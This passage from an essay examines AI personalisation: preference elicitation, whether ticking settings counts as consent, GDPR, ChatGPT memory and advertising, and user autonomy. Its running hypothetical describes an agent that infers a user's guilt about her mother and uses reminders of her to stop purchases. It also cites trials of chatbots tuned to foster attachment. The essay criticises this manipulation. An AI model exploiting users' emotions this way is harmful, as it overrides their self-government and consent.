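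$$P(\text{blunt} \mid \text{yes}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.5}{0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.5} = \frac{0.40}{0.55} \approx 0.73$$

A second, independent yes gives

$$P(\text{blunt} \mid \text{two yeses}) = \frac{0.8^2 \times 0.5}{0.8^2 \times 0.5 + 0.3^2 \times 0.5} = \frac{0.320}{0.365} \approx 0.88$$

"Independent" means that her two answers are related only through her actual preference. If the agent only rewords the question and she says yes again to be consistent, her second answer adds almost no information about that preference, and the probability should stay near 0.73.

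The agent also needs a source for the starting figure of 0.5. In *Agentic-Priors* (2026), a language model estimates a user's preferences before the user has made any choices. Across seven datasets this was more accurate than starting with no information, but most of the benefit came from the model's knowledge of the task rather than of the individual. The model also assigned far too much certainty to its estimates. An agent's first estimate of Maya's preferences would therefore mostly reflect people in general.

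Now suppose that Maya wants bluntness about her work but not about her grief. Both of the agent's questions were about a job application. She answered sincerely and the arithmetic is correct, yet the agent is now 88% sure that "Maya wants blunt criticism", which is true for work and false for grief. A third yes about work would raise the figure to 95%. If she then asks for feedback on the speech she has written for her grandmother's funeral, the agent will be even more confident that she wants bluntness, and it will be wrong. If her wishes about work are no evidence of her wishes about grief, the probability for grief should still be 50%.

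Newer systems apply the same kind of updating to many preferences at once. The system in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) first learns from complete sets of preferences which ones tend to go together. For instance, people who want detailed explanations often want worked examples too, so an answer about one changes the system's estimates of both. The system then asks whichever question should most reduce its uncertainty about the user's preferences overall. With simulated users, its replies matched preferences 80.8% of the time, compared with 68.5% for a system that had learned to ask questions by trial and error.

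In these tests the system asked five questions and estimated up to fifteen preferences. The user had stated at most five of them, and the system inferred the rest from her answers and from what other people tend to like. A company that claimed the user had stated these preferences herself would be correct for at most a third of the profile. The tests also used simulated users, who give answers that match their preferences, which real people don't always do.

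### One person in several situations

One way to deal with Maya's grief is to treat each preference as specific to a person and a situation. Li, Bose and colleagues (2025) do this in *PrefDisco*, which tests whether models can find out what a user wants. In their example, Alice likes medical jargon when revising for an exam but wants plain language when she has an emergency herself. For each task, they record which qualities matter to the user, what she prefers for each and how much weight she gives it.

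In one experiment, 21 models could ask simulated users up to five questions per task. They asked 1.42 on average, and 29% of their attempts at personalisation suited the user less well than a generic reply. Asking more would help, but a separate set of questions for every situation would soon tire real users.

In *From Fixed to Flexible*, Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026) observed how 60 people adjusted an agent's personality from one situation to another. Participants had eight five-position sliders for qualities such as decency, liveliness, depth and helpfulness. They talked to the agent about stress before a deadline, a nightmare in which a giant talking sandwich chased them, and a team they had to lead. They set all the sliders before each conversation and could then move one slider after each exchange.

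The settings participants chose depended on the situation. In the nightmare situation, 58.3% settled on an agent that was deep and engaging as well as decent and helpful. In the team situation, the same share chose one that was mainly decent and helpful. In the deadline situation, 46.7% wanted a lively partner and 38.3% wanted a calm assistant with low settings for almost everything except helpfulness. Helpfulness was high in all of these groups, so some preferences carried over between situations.

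Many people also changed their minds during a conversation. When discussing the nightmare, 63.3% moved sliders up and down in response to the agent's replies. The paper contradicts itself about the deadline, as one passage describes most people as experimenting and another describes most as settling early. One participant found it "hard to imagine what the outcome of all sliders together could be", and a quarter of participants said the sliders made little difference.

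The situations were made up, and the researchers had invited people to adjust the agent, so the study doesn't show how often users would do so at home. But given the results, a form filled in once, before the first conversation, probably can't record what a person will want in all later ones.

### Preferences people make up as they answer

All these methods assume that Maya already has a preference in each situation and that the difficulty is finding it, but sometimes she may have none until somebody asks. In the early 1970s, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets, one with a good chance of a small prize and the other with a small chance of a large prize. Many people chose the bet they were more likely to win but put a higher price on the other. If they had a fixed ranking, they would have favoured the same bet both times. They seem to have focused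 on the size of the prize when naming a price and on the chance of winning when choosing.

Psychologists call such preferences constructed because people form them while answering, from whatever the question brings to mind. This could help explain the results from the survey of seven qualities, since people think about AI in general when they answer a survey but about a specific reply when they rate one.

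The wording of a question can change the answer too. In 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. When told that the first programme would save 200 people for certain, 72% chose it over a gamble. When told that 400 people would die under the same programme, only 22% chose it. Maya might say yes to "honest feedback" and no to "harsh criticism" even if the agent would write the same reply in both cases.

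Defaults have a similar effect. In an online experiment that Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein published in 2003, 82% of people agreed to be organ donors when donation was the default, but only 42% did when they had to opt in. ChatGPT's warmth setting starts at Default. A user who leaves it there may like it that way, or may never have opened the menu.

People can also be wrong about why they like something. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977 that shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings tended to prefer the pair furthest to the right, but none of them gave its position as a reason. Maya might sincerely say that she dropped two purchases because she had checked her budget, when in fact the mention of her mother stopped her. She would then give a confident but mistaken answer if asked what kind of encouragement works.

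### Asking why

When a user's behaviour doesn't match her answers, the agent can ask her about it. Chen, van Riemsdijk and colleagues (2025) tested ways of doing this in *Why don't you do what you said you would?* They give the example of Anna, who wants to eat less sugar but puts sweets in her online shopping basket because her birthday is coming up. An agent would mistake the sweets for a lapse if it relied only on her stated goal, and might conclude that she had given up the goal if it relied only on her basket.

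In the experiment, 234 people each named a health goal and three situations in which they might not stick to it. The agent then discussed one of these situations with each person in one of three ways. Some people answered open questions, mostly about why something mattered to them. Others answered open questions about the people involved, the circumstances and their own values, and the rest answered the same questions by multiple choice. Finally, the agent summed up each person's reasons, and the person rated the summary.

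Multiple choice produced the least complete summaries, with an average rating of 3.78 out of 5, compared with 4.17 for the open questions on the same topics. The repeated "why" questions gave more complete summaries than multiple choice, but a worse experience than the specific open questions, and people felt less proud of themselves afterwards. The researchers suggest that "why" can sound like a demand for a justification. Repeating the question also became less productive, with something new in 83% of answers to the first question but only 27% of answers to the fourth.

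The participants discussed lapses they expected rather than ones that had just happened, so real conversations might be more uncomfortable. Still, the approach doesn't require deciding whether words or actions show the true preference. If Maya buys the headphones, she could explain that her office is noisy and that she still wants to save. Her explanation may be mistaken, as the stockings example shows, but she can add facts that can't be learned from her purchases.

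### Why stated preferences still count

A defender of asking can accept all these problems and reply that the alternatives are worse, because the agent then has to guess about the user without involving her. This is a good reply. Framing and defaults affect what people choose as well as what they say, so they also affect an agent that watches Maya's behaviour. Its inferences can easily be wrong, too, since somebody who writes late at night and often cancels plans might be lonely or might work shifts.

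Inference also has only a small advantage over asking. In the lottery experiment, past choices beat written instructions by only three percentage points. Chen, Zheng and Zhu found that no kind of personal information, including a person's own past ratings, improved their predictions of which reply someone would prefer by more than 0.13 percentage points. A better general model, with no information about the individual, improved them by 1.11 points. Even an agent that perfectly predicted what users would rate highly could favour replies that are bad for them.

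Asking also gives users more control over what the agent assumes about them. Maya knows what she put on the form, so she can notice when the agent misreads it, and she can change her answer. If the agent infers from the timing of her messages that she is lonely, she may never find out and so never have the chance to correct it. This is a reason to give her answers weight even where an inference would predict her choices slightly better.

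Some of a user's stated preferences deserve more weight than others. A specific request about the agent's behaviour, made after she has seen how it behaves, is good evidence of what she wants. A request for "short answers" is nearly as good, although she may want a longer one when she asks about a pension. A request for "a warm tone" leaves the company to decide most of the details. Her request for encouragement to save is good evidence that she wants to save, but weak evidence of which kinds of encouragement she would welcome. No question on the form mentioned guilt, so the company can't claim she said she wanted it.

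## Whether stating a preference is giving consent

The second premise of the argument from asking is that Maya's answers are valid consent to everything the agent does differently for her. The company can defend the remark about her mother only if Maya permitted it, but people can want something without giving anyone permission to make it happen.

### Permission as the waiving of a claim

Philosophers usually explain consent in terms of claims. Maya has a claim against her neighbour that he stay out of her flat, meaning that he owes this to her. If she invites him to dinner, she waives the claim for the evening and he may come in. Joseph Raz called this kind of ability a normative power, which is the power to change what others may do by an act intended to change it. Heidi Hurd wrote in 1996 of the "moral magic" of consent, because it makes a visit permissible that would otherwise be a trespass.

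A preference doesn't release anyone from a duty. A man may want a new hip without having agreed to an operation, and a surgeon who operated on him in his sleep would wrong him, even if he was pleased with the hip. People can also give permission for something they would prefer not to happen. If Maya lends her sister the car while hoping that she takes the bus, her sister may still take the car.

Philosophers disagree about what consent is. Larry Alexander holds that it is a state of mind, roughly a decision to give up one's objection. David Owens and Tom Dougherty hold that a person has to communicate it. On either view, Maya did not consent to the remark about her mother. She never decided to give up her objection to such remarks, because she had never thought about them, and she never told anyone that they were allowed.

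A defender of personalisation can reply that much of it needs no consent. Maya has no right to a chatbot that avoids emojis, and the company could make a warm tone the default for everyone without wronging her. Where she has no right to waive, her preference is a good reason to do as she asks. This is correct, so the second premise matters only for things that would wrong her without her consent. The likely candidates are keeping a record of her private remarks, drawing conclusions about her state of mind, and playing on her feelings.

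### What makes consent valid

Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp, in their 1986 history of informed consent in medicine, distinguished two senses of the term. In the first, a person authorises something with substantial understanding and free from control by others. In the second, consent is whatever satisfies an institution's rules, such as a signature on a hospital form. A patient can sign a form, or a user click "Accept", without understanding what it says. The argument from asking depends on Maya giving consent in the first sense, which has several conditions.

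To consent, Maya has to be competent, meaning able to understand and weigh the decision. Competence depends on the decision, so a child may be competent to choose a chatbot's tone but not to hand over years of private conversation. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) requires users under 18 to have a parent's permission. Maya is an adult who filled in her form on an ordinary afternoon, so her competence isn't in doubt, though it might be if she changed her settings at two in the morning after a bereavement.

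She also needs the relevant information, although philosophers disagree about how much. In a paper on sexual deception, Dougherty argues that deceiving someone about anything that would have changed her answer undermines her consent. Critics find this too demanding, since people can refuse for trivial or eccentric reasons. A weaker test requires only that she understand the main features and risks of what she is agreeing to. A record of which remarks make her feel guilty would probably count as a main feature of a memory system, so her consent to that record fails the weaker test too.

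A user's choice has to be voluntary to count as consent. Alan Wertheimer judges coercion by comparing what happens if she refuses with what she is entitled to anyway, so a company that owes her no chatbot doesn't coerce her by offering one on conditions. But the pressure to accept grows with use. If the company changes its conditions after a year, refusing may mean losing an assistant that has her savings plan, job applications and sister's allergies on file. Tools for moving memories to a rival assistant reduce that pressure.

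Consent also has to be specific. Onora O'Neill pointed out in 2003 that people consent to something under a description, and that their consent doesn't automatically extend to what follows from it, even logically. For example, a woman who agrees to a genetic test for a heart condition has not thereby agreed to learn that the man who raised her isn't her father, even if the same sample shows both. Similarly, a user who agrees to have her words stored may not know what a system can infer from them.

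Finally, Maya has to be able to withdraw her consent. Some consent cannot be withdrawn once somebody has acted on it, such as consent to donate a kidney, but personalisation continues for months or years. If Maya could never take back her permission, she would be tied to a decision she made before her first conversation.

### What Maya's answers permit

Maya and the company may have understood the boxes she ticked differently, so neither side's private thoughts can settle what she permitted. In *The Scope of Consent* (2021), Dougherty argues that what a person consents to depends on the evidence about how to interpret what they did. Here that evidence is the wording of the form, any explanation beside it, and what people generally expect of a chatbot.

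On that evidence, a request for a "warm tone" permits friendly greetings and gentler phrasing. It doesn't permit the agent to call a weak job application strong, because the user asked only for a change in manner. Nor does it permit the agent to use its friendliness to keep her talking after she has said she is going to bed.

"Memory of past chats" permits the application to store her savings target and use it when she asks about headphones. It also permits some inference, since if she has mentioned being vegetarian, she would expect the agent to leave out steakhouses without asking. The inference about guilt fits this description less easily. The agent draws it from her reactions rather than from anything she told it, and uses it to change what she does, whereas the note about vegetarian food helps it answer her question.

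The company has a better argument if it combines two of Maya's answers. She asked it to remember her and to push her to save, so it may use what it remembers to push her. A friend who had agreed to both would naturally draw on what he knew about her, but a considerate friend would also know that asking for encouragement isn't asking him to bring up her mother's disappointment. Even if the form could be read either way, the company wrote it and could easily have added a question, while Maya couldn't have known that anything needed clarifying. It seems fair for the company to bear the risk of the ambiguity.

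Suppose the form had a fifth box: "Learn which appeals work on me, including guilt, and use them to help me save." If Maya understood this and ticked it, she would have permitted the inference and its use. The second premise would then be much more plausible, although the influence might still be manipulative despite her consent.

Maya's mother has claims of her own, which Maya cannot waive. The agent has her name, her worries and the promise she got from Maya, and nobody has asked her about any of it. Real products collect information about bystanders too. If a ChatGPT user connects an address book, OpenAI uploads information from it and checks which of the contacts use its services. It can later tell the user if any of the other contacts join.

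### Memories that users didn't ask for

Users may specifically request little of what a product stores about them. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash and colleagues examined 2,050 saved ChatGPT memories from 80 people who had used their right under EU law to obtain their data and then donated it to research. To find out whether the user or the system had started each memory, they searched the user's preceding message for words such as "remember", "store" and "forget". Only 84 messages contained one, so they attributed the other 96% of memories to the system. The search would miss a user who wrote "keep this in mind", but such phrases are unlikely to account for much of the 96%.

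A language model then labelled 28% of the memories as containing personal data as EU law defines it, 7% as containing information in the law's specially protected categories, such as health or religion, and 52% as containing psychological insights. ChatGPT had stored information about the health of 35% of the participants, although OpenAI's documentation stated that it was trained not to remember sensitive information unless asked.

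The 28% figure is rough, because the model's labels for the legal categories matched the researchers' labels only 74% of the time. It is also probably too low under EU law, which counts any information relating to an identifiable person as personal data. Almost any note in a named person's account relates to that person, but the model seems to have searched for plainly identifying details, such as names.

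The 52% figure, by contrast, makes the memories seem more intimate than they were. Among the psychological memories, 73% recorded a desire, a category that includes ordinary preferences and goals, and 14% recorded an emotion. One memory recorded that the user sometimes felt lonely despite having friends and family, which is close to what Maya's agent inferred about her. Others may have recorded only something like a wish to learn Spanish.

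Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, found much the same pattern in a larger group. They analysed 179,057 conversations donated by 1,057 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and classed more than 95% of memory entries as automatic. About a fifth of the conversations contained personal health information. The memory system also tended to record passing symptoms as lasting traits. For example, a few complaints about bad nights might be stored as "has insomnia". A user who had agreed to have her complaints stored would then have a diagnosis on file that she never gave.

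Zaman and Hoque describe these entries as made without users' prompting or consent, but prompting and consent are different. Someone who left memory on after reading that ChatGPT may save details without being asked has arguably permitted some of the saving. Neither study measured what users had read or agreed to beforehand. The studies do show that users rarely ask for a particular memory to be saved, so a company that claims consent has to rely on a general permission given earlier. That permission would have to be informed and specific enough to cover a note about loneliness.

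Both studies describe the feature before OpenAI's June 2026 update. Since then, ChatGPT has built more of its memory in the background from many conversations, so counting how often people write "remember" is less informative. Users have also gained some control. They can read and correct a summary, and tell ChatGPT which topics to bring up and when. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*, they can also edit or delete the information behind a personalised answer. These tools help people object to a memory once it exists, but they don't involve asking users before it is created.

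### The case against relying on consent

In 2013 the legal scholar Daniel Solove coined the term "privacy self-management" for telling people how their data is used and leaving the decision to them. He thought this was too much to expect of people. Most don't read privacy policies, and those who do often lack the background to judge the risks. Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor estimated in 2008 that Americans would each need about 200 hours a year to read the privacy policy of every website they visited.

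Better education wouldn't remove the remaining problems, because they come from the way data accumulate. Maya's late messages are harmless on their own, and so is a remark about a cancelled dinner, but together they suggest that she is lonely. She decides what to share one message at a time, and she can't weigh a risk that depends on what she will write in March and on methods of analysis that nobody has invented yet.

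Solove thought the law should keep consent, because regulators who decided for everyone which uses of data were acceptable would override people who understood a trade and wanted to make it. In *Murky Consent* (2024) he proposed treating most privacy consent as a weak permission. A company that relied on it would get only a limited licence to use the data, and would owe the user duties such as loyalty and respect for her reasonable expectations. Under such a rule, Maya's tick beside "memory" would still let the company make limited use of her data, but the company could not cite it to justify playing on her guilt.

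Solon Barocas and Helen Nissenbaum raised two further objections in 2014, one of them about notice. A notice short enough to understand in a minute leaves out the details that matter, and adding them makes it too long to read. For example, "We use your chats to personalise your experience" is clear and true, but it covers both restaurant tips and the remark about Maya's mother without distinguishing between them.

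Their other objection, which they called the tyranny of the minority, is that a company can learn about people who refuse from people who agree. The American retailer Target studied the purchases of women who had signed up for its baby registry and used the patterns to predict which other customers were pregnant. A chatbot company could do something similar. Suppose 10,000 users let it study which appeals work on them, and 60% of those who write late at night about cancelled plans abandon a purchase when a reply mentions a relative, compared with 20% of the others. The company can then estimate a 60% chance of the same response from anyone else who fits that description. Even if Maya had refused every form of memory, one evening's conversation could be enough to show that she fits it.

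An estimate like this doesn't obviously wrong her. A perceptive shop assistant might make the same guess, and nobody needs permission to notice things. Using the guess to make her feel guilty is easier to object to. Either way, the estimate didn't depend on her consent, so stricter rules for obtaining it would not prevent the estimate.

### Asking in layers, at the right moment and again

Defenders of consent have improved on the single long notice with the layered notice, which puts a short summary first and keeps the details a click away. This helps if the summary leads with the uses of their data that people would find surprising, but if it leads with the reassuring ones, users who read only the summary will be worse informed than they think.

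Just-in-time consent means asking users when the question becomes relevant. Before mentioning her mother again, the agent could tell Maya that she has twice dropped a purchase after such a reminder and ask whether she wants more reminders like that. She would then be deciding about something specific that she has experienced. But the application would already have drawn the inference, so she could only permit or refuse its use. The question would also remind her of her mother, possibly while she is looking at headphones.

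Renewable consent lapses after a fixed period unless the user gives it again. It suits people whose circumstances change, and it lets Maya decide again once she has seen how the agent behaves. Its drawback is the number of requests, since having to approve everything can make people feel less in control, as it did in the experiment with agents that wrote to colleagues and relatives. Requests for consent therefore work best when they are rare and concern something unusual, but then the company has to judge what is unusual.

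Barocas and Nissenbaum proposed relying less on consent. A patient can sign a short form before an operation because the surgeon has professional duties whatever the form contains. The patient only has to permit a few departures from what she could otherwise expect. Better consent screens could work the same way for Maya if the company already owed her some protection whether or not she read anything.

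### Consent in EU data protection law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, uses an idea of consent close to the philosophers'. Article 4(11) defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of a person's wishes, made by a statement or clear affirmative act. Silence and pre-ticked boxes don't count.

Article 7 also requires the company to be able to prove that the person consented. If it asks for consent in a document that also covers other matters, it must keep the request clearly distinct and use plain language. People may withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as consenting. When judging whether consent was free, authorities must take the "utmost account" of whether the company made its service conditional on consent to a use of data that the service didn't need.

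Article 9 gives stricter protection to data about health, religion, political opinions, sexual orientation and several other subjects. Companies may process such data only if the person gives explicit consent or another listed exception applies. In 2022 the EU's highest court held that this protection extends to information that reveals a person's sexual orientation only indirectly. If Maya's agent concluded that she was depressed, the conclusion would very likely count as health data. It is less clear whether a conclusion that she was lonely would count, since loneliness isn't an illness.

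If Maya lived in the EU, her tick beside "memory" would be a clear affirmative act, but it probably wouldn't be informed or specific enough to count as consent to the inference about guilt. The processing could still be lawful, because consent is only one of six legal grounds for using personal data. A company may also process data it needs to perform a contract with the user, or rely on its own or somebody else's legitimate interests, provided that the user's interests and rights don't outweigh them. The user can object to processing based on legitimate interests, but the company doesn't have to ask her first. Neither contract nor legitimate interests is enough on its own for the data that Article 9 protects.

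OpenAI relies on consent for very little of its personalisation in Europe:

| What OpenAI does | Legal ground it gives |
|---|---|
| Follows a user's custom instructions | Contract |
| Personalises features and content, or suggests topics | Legitimate interests |
| Shows personalised advertisements | Consent |
| Shows generic advertisements | Legitimate interests |
| Trains models on chats, if the user's setting allows it | Legitimate interests |

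Even when ChatGPT follows a user's custom instructions exactly, OpenAI's legal justification is that it is performing a contract, so the company can comply with the law without assuming that stating a preference is giving consent. It would need that assumption to argue that users had morally authorised the tailoring, and a finding that the tailoring was lawful wouldn't show that the assumption is true.

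As of early December 2026, the EU has not amended these rules on consent, but it is discussing changes to the GDPR. The European Commission's proposal, known as the Digital Omnibus, would make targeted changes to it and let people set their cookie choices once in their browser, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*. Member state governments agreed on a negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that they want to keep the present definition of personal data and simplify the use of data for training AI. The campaign group noyb objects in *AI* that the text creates "massive loopholes for AI". It describes the change as passed, but the governments still have to negotiate with the Parliament.

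A separate law on AI is further along. The Council adopted it on 29 June, according to Digital Policy Alert. It amends the AI Act, which bans certain manipulative systems, but it does not change the GDPR's definition of consent.

### Using chats to choose advertisements

Advertising is a clear example of a company using information for a purpose other than the one people gave it for. ChatGPT's memory launched in April 2024, and someone who let it remember her during the first year and a half was agreeing to a more helpful assistant. OpenAI began testing advertisements in the United States on 9 February 2026. According to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI matched advertisements to the topic of the conversation, past chats and earlier reactions to advertisements. Users could turn this personalisation off.

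OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* sets out the current terms. Advertisements may appear on the free plan and on Go, the cheaper paid plan. If personalisation is on, OpenAI can use past chats and memories to help select them. If it is off, OpenAI uses the current conversation and basic details such as general location. Advertisers see only totals, such as views and clicks. Advertisements don't appear near sensitive subjects such as health or politics, and the company states that they don't influence ChatGPT's answers.

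These safeguards deal with leaks and biased advice, but a user who lets an agent remember what she tells it still hasn't agreed to advertising. If Maya's agent worked like this, it could tell her that a 60-euro pair would do and show an advertisement for the 180-euro pair directly below. The reply would follow her instructions, but the advertisement would work against the only request on her form about her money.

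OpenAI says it will ask users before it starts personalising advertisements, according to Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*. Euronews' *ChatGPT to start showing ads across Europe next week* (2026) reported the launch in August, and the privacy policy makes consent the legal ground in Europe. The help page adds that personalised advertisements are not initially available in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. The condition of specificity requires a separate request for a definite new purpose.

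Whether people can refuse freely is less certain. Digiday's *OpenAI builds offerings on consent as it expands ChatGPT ads to Europe* quotes Clara Westbrook, a data privacy lawyer, who worries that users may feel pressed to pay if they want no advertisements at all. OpenAI also offers a free version without advertisements, but with fewer messages and no image generation. Westbrook's worry applies mainly to advertising itself. A user who refuses only the personalisation keeps the same service and sees generic advertisements. She loses little by refusing, so any consent she gives to personalisation is more likely to be voluntary.

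In October 2025, Meta (2025) announced that from 16 December it would use people's interactions with its AI features, including its assistant, Meta AI, to personalise content and advertisements on its platforms. PPC Land reports that the company does not use conversations about health, religion, politics and several other sensitive subjects for advertising. According to Open Terms Archive's *Trends in AI data collection by Big Tech and regulatory responses*, Meta left the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea out of the change and gave users elsewhere no way to opt out. Those users can still adjust the advertisements they see.

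A defender might answer that Meta notified people weeks in advance and that those who kept using the assistant agreed. Silence can amount to consent, as when a chairwoman asks whether anyone objects to ending early and nobody speaks. The philosopher A. John Simmons argued that this requires people to know that their silence will count as a yes, and to have a reasonable way of saying no. If a user can say no only by giving up Meta AI, that is a poor substitute for a reasonable way of refusing, especially as she may have had conversations with it before she heard of the change.

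European regulators have also refused to treat use of a service as agreement to targeted advertising. As Digiday recounts, Meta argued that such advertising was part of its contract with users, and regulators fined it €390 million in January 2023. Meta then cited legitimate interests as its legal basis, but could no longer do so after a July 2023 ruling by the EU's highest court, which left consent as the remaining option.

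*Meta now wants to use your activity from other websites* (Gangwar, 2026) reported in June 2026 that Meta would use people's activity with other businesses to personalise its AI's replies, starting in the United States and several other countries. Users can switch off this personalisation, but Meta still collects the data. *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object* (Cole, 2026) described new terms in October under which people in the UK or EU can object to certain uses of their information for AI. A right to object protects only people who hear of it and act, so everyone else's data is used without their agreement.

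When Meta launched its AI product Muse in the United Kingdom in November, the country's data protection regulator, the ICO, set a broader standard. Its *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026) requires that "users and the wider public" can meaningfully understand and control how their data is used in Muse. That standard would cover Maya's mother, who has never used her daughter's agent.

Not every company uses chats in these ways. *Which AI Chatbots Show Ads?* (Zoltan, 2026) lists the Gemini app, Claude and Perplexity as free of advertisements on 6 December 2026, though Google is recruiting someone to bring advertisements to Gemini. People who let these assistants remember information about them today can't know whether that information will also be used for advertising later.

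### What deletion erases

If Maya withdraws her consent, the agent should stop using what it has stored about her. In ChatGPT, the effect of withdrawing depends on which control a user finds and uses. The following table draws on OpenAI's current policy and help pages.

| What the user does | What goes or stops | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes a chat | The chat, normally within 30 days | Memories drawn from it |
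| Deletes a memory | The memory, normally within 30 days | The chat it came from |
| Turns off personalised advertisements | Use of other chats and past reactions to choose them | Advertisements based on the current chat |
| Deletes advertising data | The history and topics used for advertisements, within 30 days | Chats |

OpenAI keeps some deleted material for longer for legal and security reasons, for example after a subpoena or when it has banned an account. If the user had allowed training, it also keeps material that it has already separated from their account and stripped of identifying details for that purpose. Deleting a conversation doesn't reverse any training already done on it.

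Under Article 7 of the GDPR, withdrawing consent does not affect the lawfulness of what a company did before. A user may also ask the company to erase data it held on the basis of her consent, if it has no other legal ground for keeping them. If the company relied on legitimate interests from the start, she has no consent to withdraw and has to object instead. Most users couldn't say which procedure applies to a stored note about their loneliness.

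To withdraw her consent, Maya would have to find the chats about her mother, the note about her promise and the record that guilt works on her. She knows about the chats and perhaps the note, but she has never seen the record, so she wouldn't think to look for it. If two months of reminders have taught her to feel that buying anything for herself lets her mother down, she will go on feeling that way even after the company deletes everything.

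## Autonomy when the agent can change what the user wants

The third premise of the argument from asking is that Maya's preferences are her own. When she filled in the form, the agent hadn't influenced any of them. Suppose that two months later the application invites her to review her settings. She has come to feel that buying things for herself is selfish, which had never occurred to her before, and she asks for more reminders about her mother. The company can cite her new answer, but its agent helped to produce it.

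A preference can be Maya's own even if other people influenced it. She learned thrift from her mother and got her taste in music from a cousin, and nobody thinks this makes her less autonomous. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy*, every account of autonomy tries to distinguish influences that undermine self-government from those that merely play a part in it. Philosophers' usual examples of undermining influences are brainwashing and addiction, but ten minutes of friendly conversation with an agent every evening is much harder to classify.

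### What four weeks of conversation can change

There is experimental evidence that such conversations affect what people want. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports two randomised trials with 3,534 adults in the United Kingdom. The researchers altered a language model with a steering vector, a pattern of numbers added to or subtracted from the model's internal activity as it wrote. Adding the vector made the model "relationship-seeking", meaning that it joked, claimed to have feelings and confided in the user, while subtracting it made the model formal and distant. The researchers varied the vector's strength to produce five versions, with the unaltered model in the middle.

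In the main trial, 2,028 people talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomised whether people discussed personal matters or British politics, and whether the model could draw on their earlier conversations. In the other trial, 1,506 people had a single conversation and returned a month later. The researchers recruited both groups from the same pool but didn't randomly assign people to one trial or the other, so comparing the two trials gives weaker evidence than comparing groups within either one.

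After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the distant ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, as ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell a little with each session and ratings of the distant ones slowly rose. People never found the relationship-seeking versions clearly more helpful.

Meanwhile, people became more attached. Every week they reported how sad they felt when their conversations ended, which the researchers call separation distress. It was about 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions. It rose with every version, by 1.9 points a week on average, and faster with the relationship-seeking ones. Most of the rise came in the final week, so it may partly reflect the approaching loss of the chatbot. After four weeks with a relationship-seeking version, people also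 became 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. A single conversation made no clear difference to this a month later.

Psychologists distinguish between liking something and wanting more of it, though the two usually go together. In this trial, Kirk and colleagues classed 23% of participants as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less. They estimate that one additional person would show this pattern for every 23 given a relationship-seeking version instead of a distant one.

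The relationship-seeking versions had no discernible benefit for depression, anxiety, loneliness or general well-being. People readily noticed when the model had memory, but it had no effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful they found the model. Memory made the chatbot seem slightly more like a friend, by 3 points, and made AI seem more conscious, by 4.5 points. So by ticking "memory", Maya might change how she regards the agent without changing how much she enjoys it.

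These effects are small, and a person can be sad to lose something she has good reasons to want. But participants were randomly assigned to versions of the chatbot, so the differences in what they wanted afterwards came from the version they used. A company that sets its agent's warmth similarly decides which version all its users get.

### Endorsing one's own desires

Harry Frankfurt proposed in 1971 that what matters is a person's attitude to her own desires. Lecture notes from Pomona College explain one of his examples, a doctor who wants to feel his patients' craving for a drug so that he can understand them. The doctor has a second-order desire, which is a desire to have a certain desire, but he doesn't want the craving to make him take the drug. If he did, he would have what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition.

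Frankfurt compared two addicts who take the drug they crave. The unwilling addict wishes the craving didn't move him, so he takes the drug against his will. The willing addict is delighted with his craving, and Frankfurt holds that he takes the drug freely, even though his addiction would have made him take it anyway. Philosophers have built an account of autonomy on the idea that a desire is a person's own if she identifies with it.

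On this account, Maya's wish to save is her own because she wants to act on it rather than on her wish for headphones. Her guilt may be her own too. If she thinks only guilt would stop her spending, and is glad that it does, she resembles the willing addict.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes two difficulties with the idea of identifying with a desire. Identifying with a desire could mean merely recognising it as part of oneself, which an unhappy addict can do, or approving of it, which people often don't do even with traits that are plainly theirs. The second difficulty matters more for Maya. An agent that can make her feel guilty about headphones may also be able to make her glad of the guilt. Checking her gladness against a third-order desire only moves the problem up a level, with no obvious place to stop.

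According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, Frankfurt later replied that a person need only be satisfied with her motives, meaning that she feels no "restlessness or resistance". This ends the regress, but an agent that has practised reassuring Maya for two months is in a good position to remove her restlessness, whether or not it was justified.

In his early work, Gerald Dworkin argued that someone who identifies with his motives still lacks autonomy if other people influenced him so decisively that we wouldn't call the result his own choice. This condition makes the source of Maya's approval relevant, but it doesn't specify which influences undermine autonomy.

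### How a desire came about

Maya might have become thriftier in either of two ways. In one, the agent explains what an emergency fund is for, and she reads about the subject and decides that she needs one. In the other, the agent mentions her mother whenever she is looking at a shop. Either way, she ends up with the same savings, the same wish to save and the same approval of that wish. If autonomy depends only on her present attitudes, she is equally autonomous in both cases.

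John Christman's account of autonomy can separate them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, a person acts autonomously on a desire only if she wouldn't reject it after reflecting, in a minimally rational way, on how she came to have it. Maya would probably stand by a wish that came from her reading. If she saw the record of what makes her feel guilty, and the replies based on it, she might angrily reject her new feeling about selfishness, which would then fail Christman's test. But she might instead say that she had needed a push. The feeling would then pass, because she doesn't have to approve of how she came to have it as long as she doesn't reject it.

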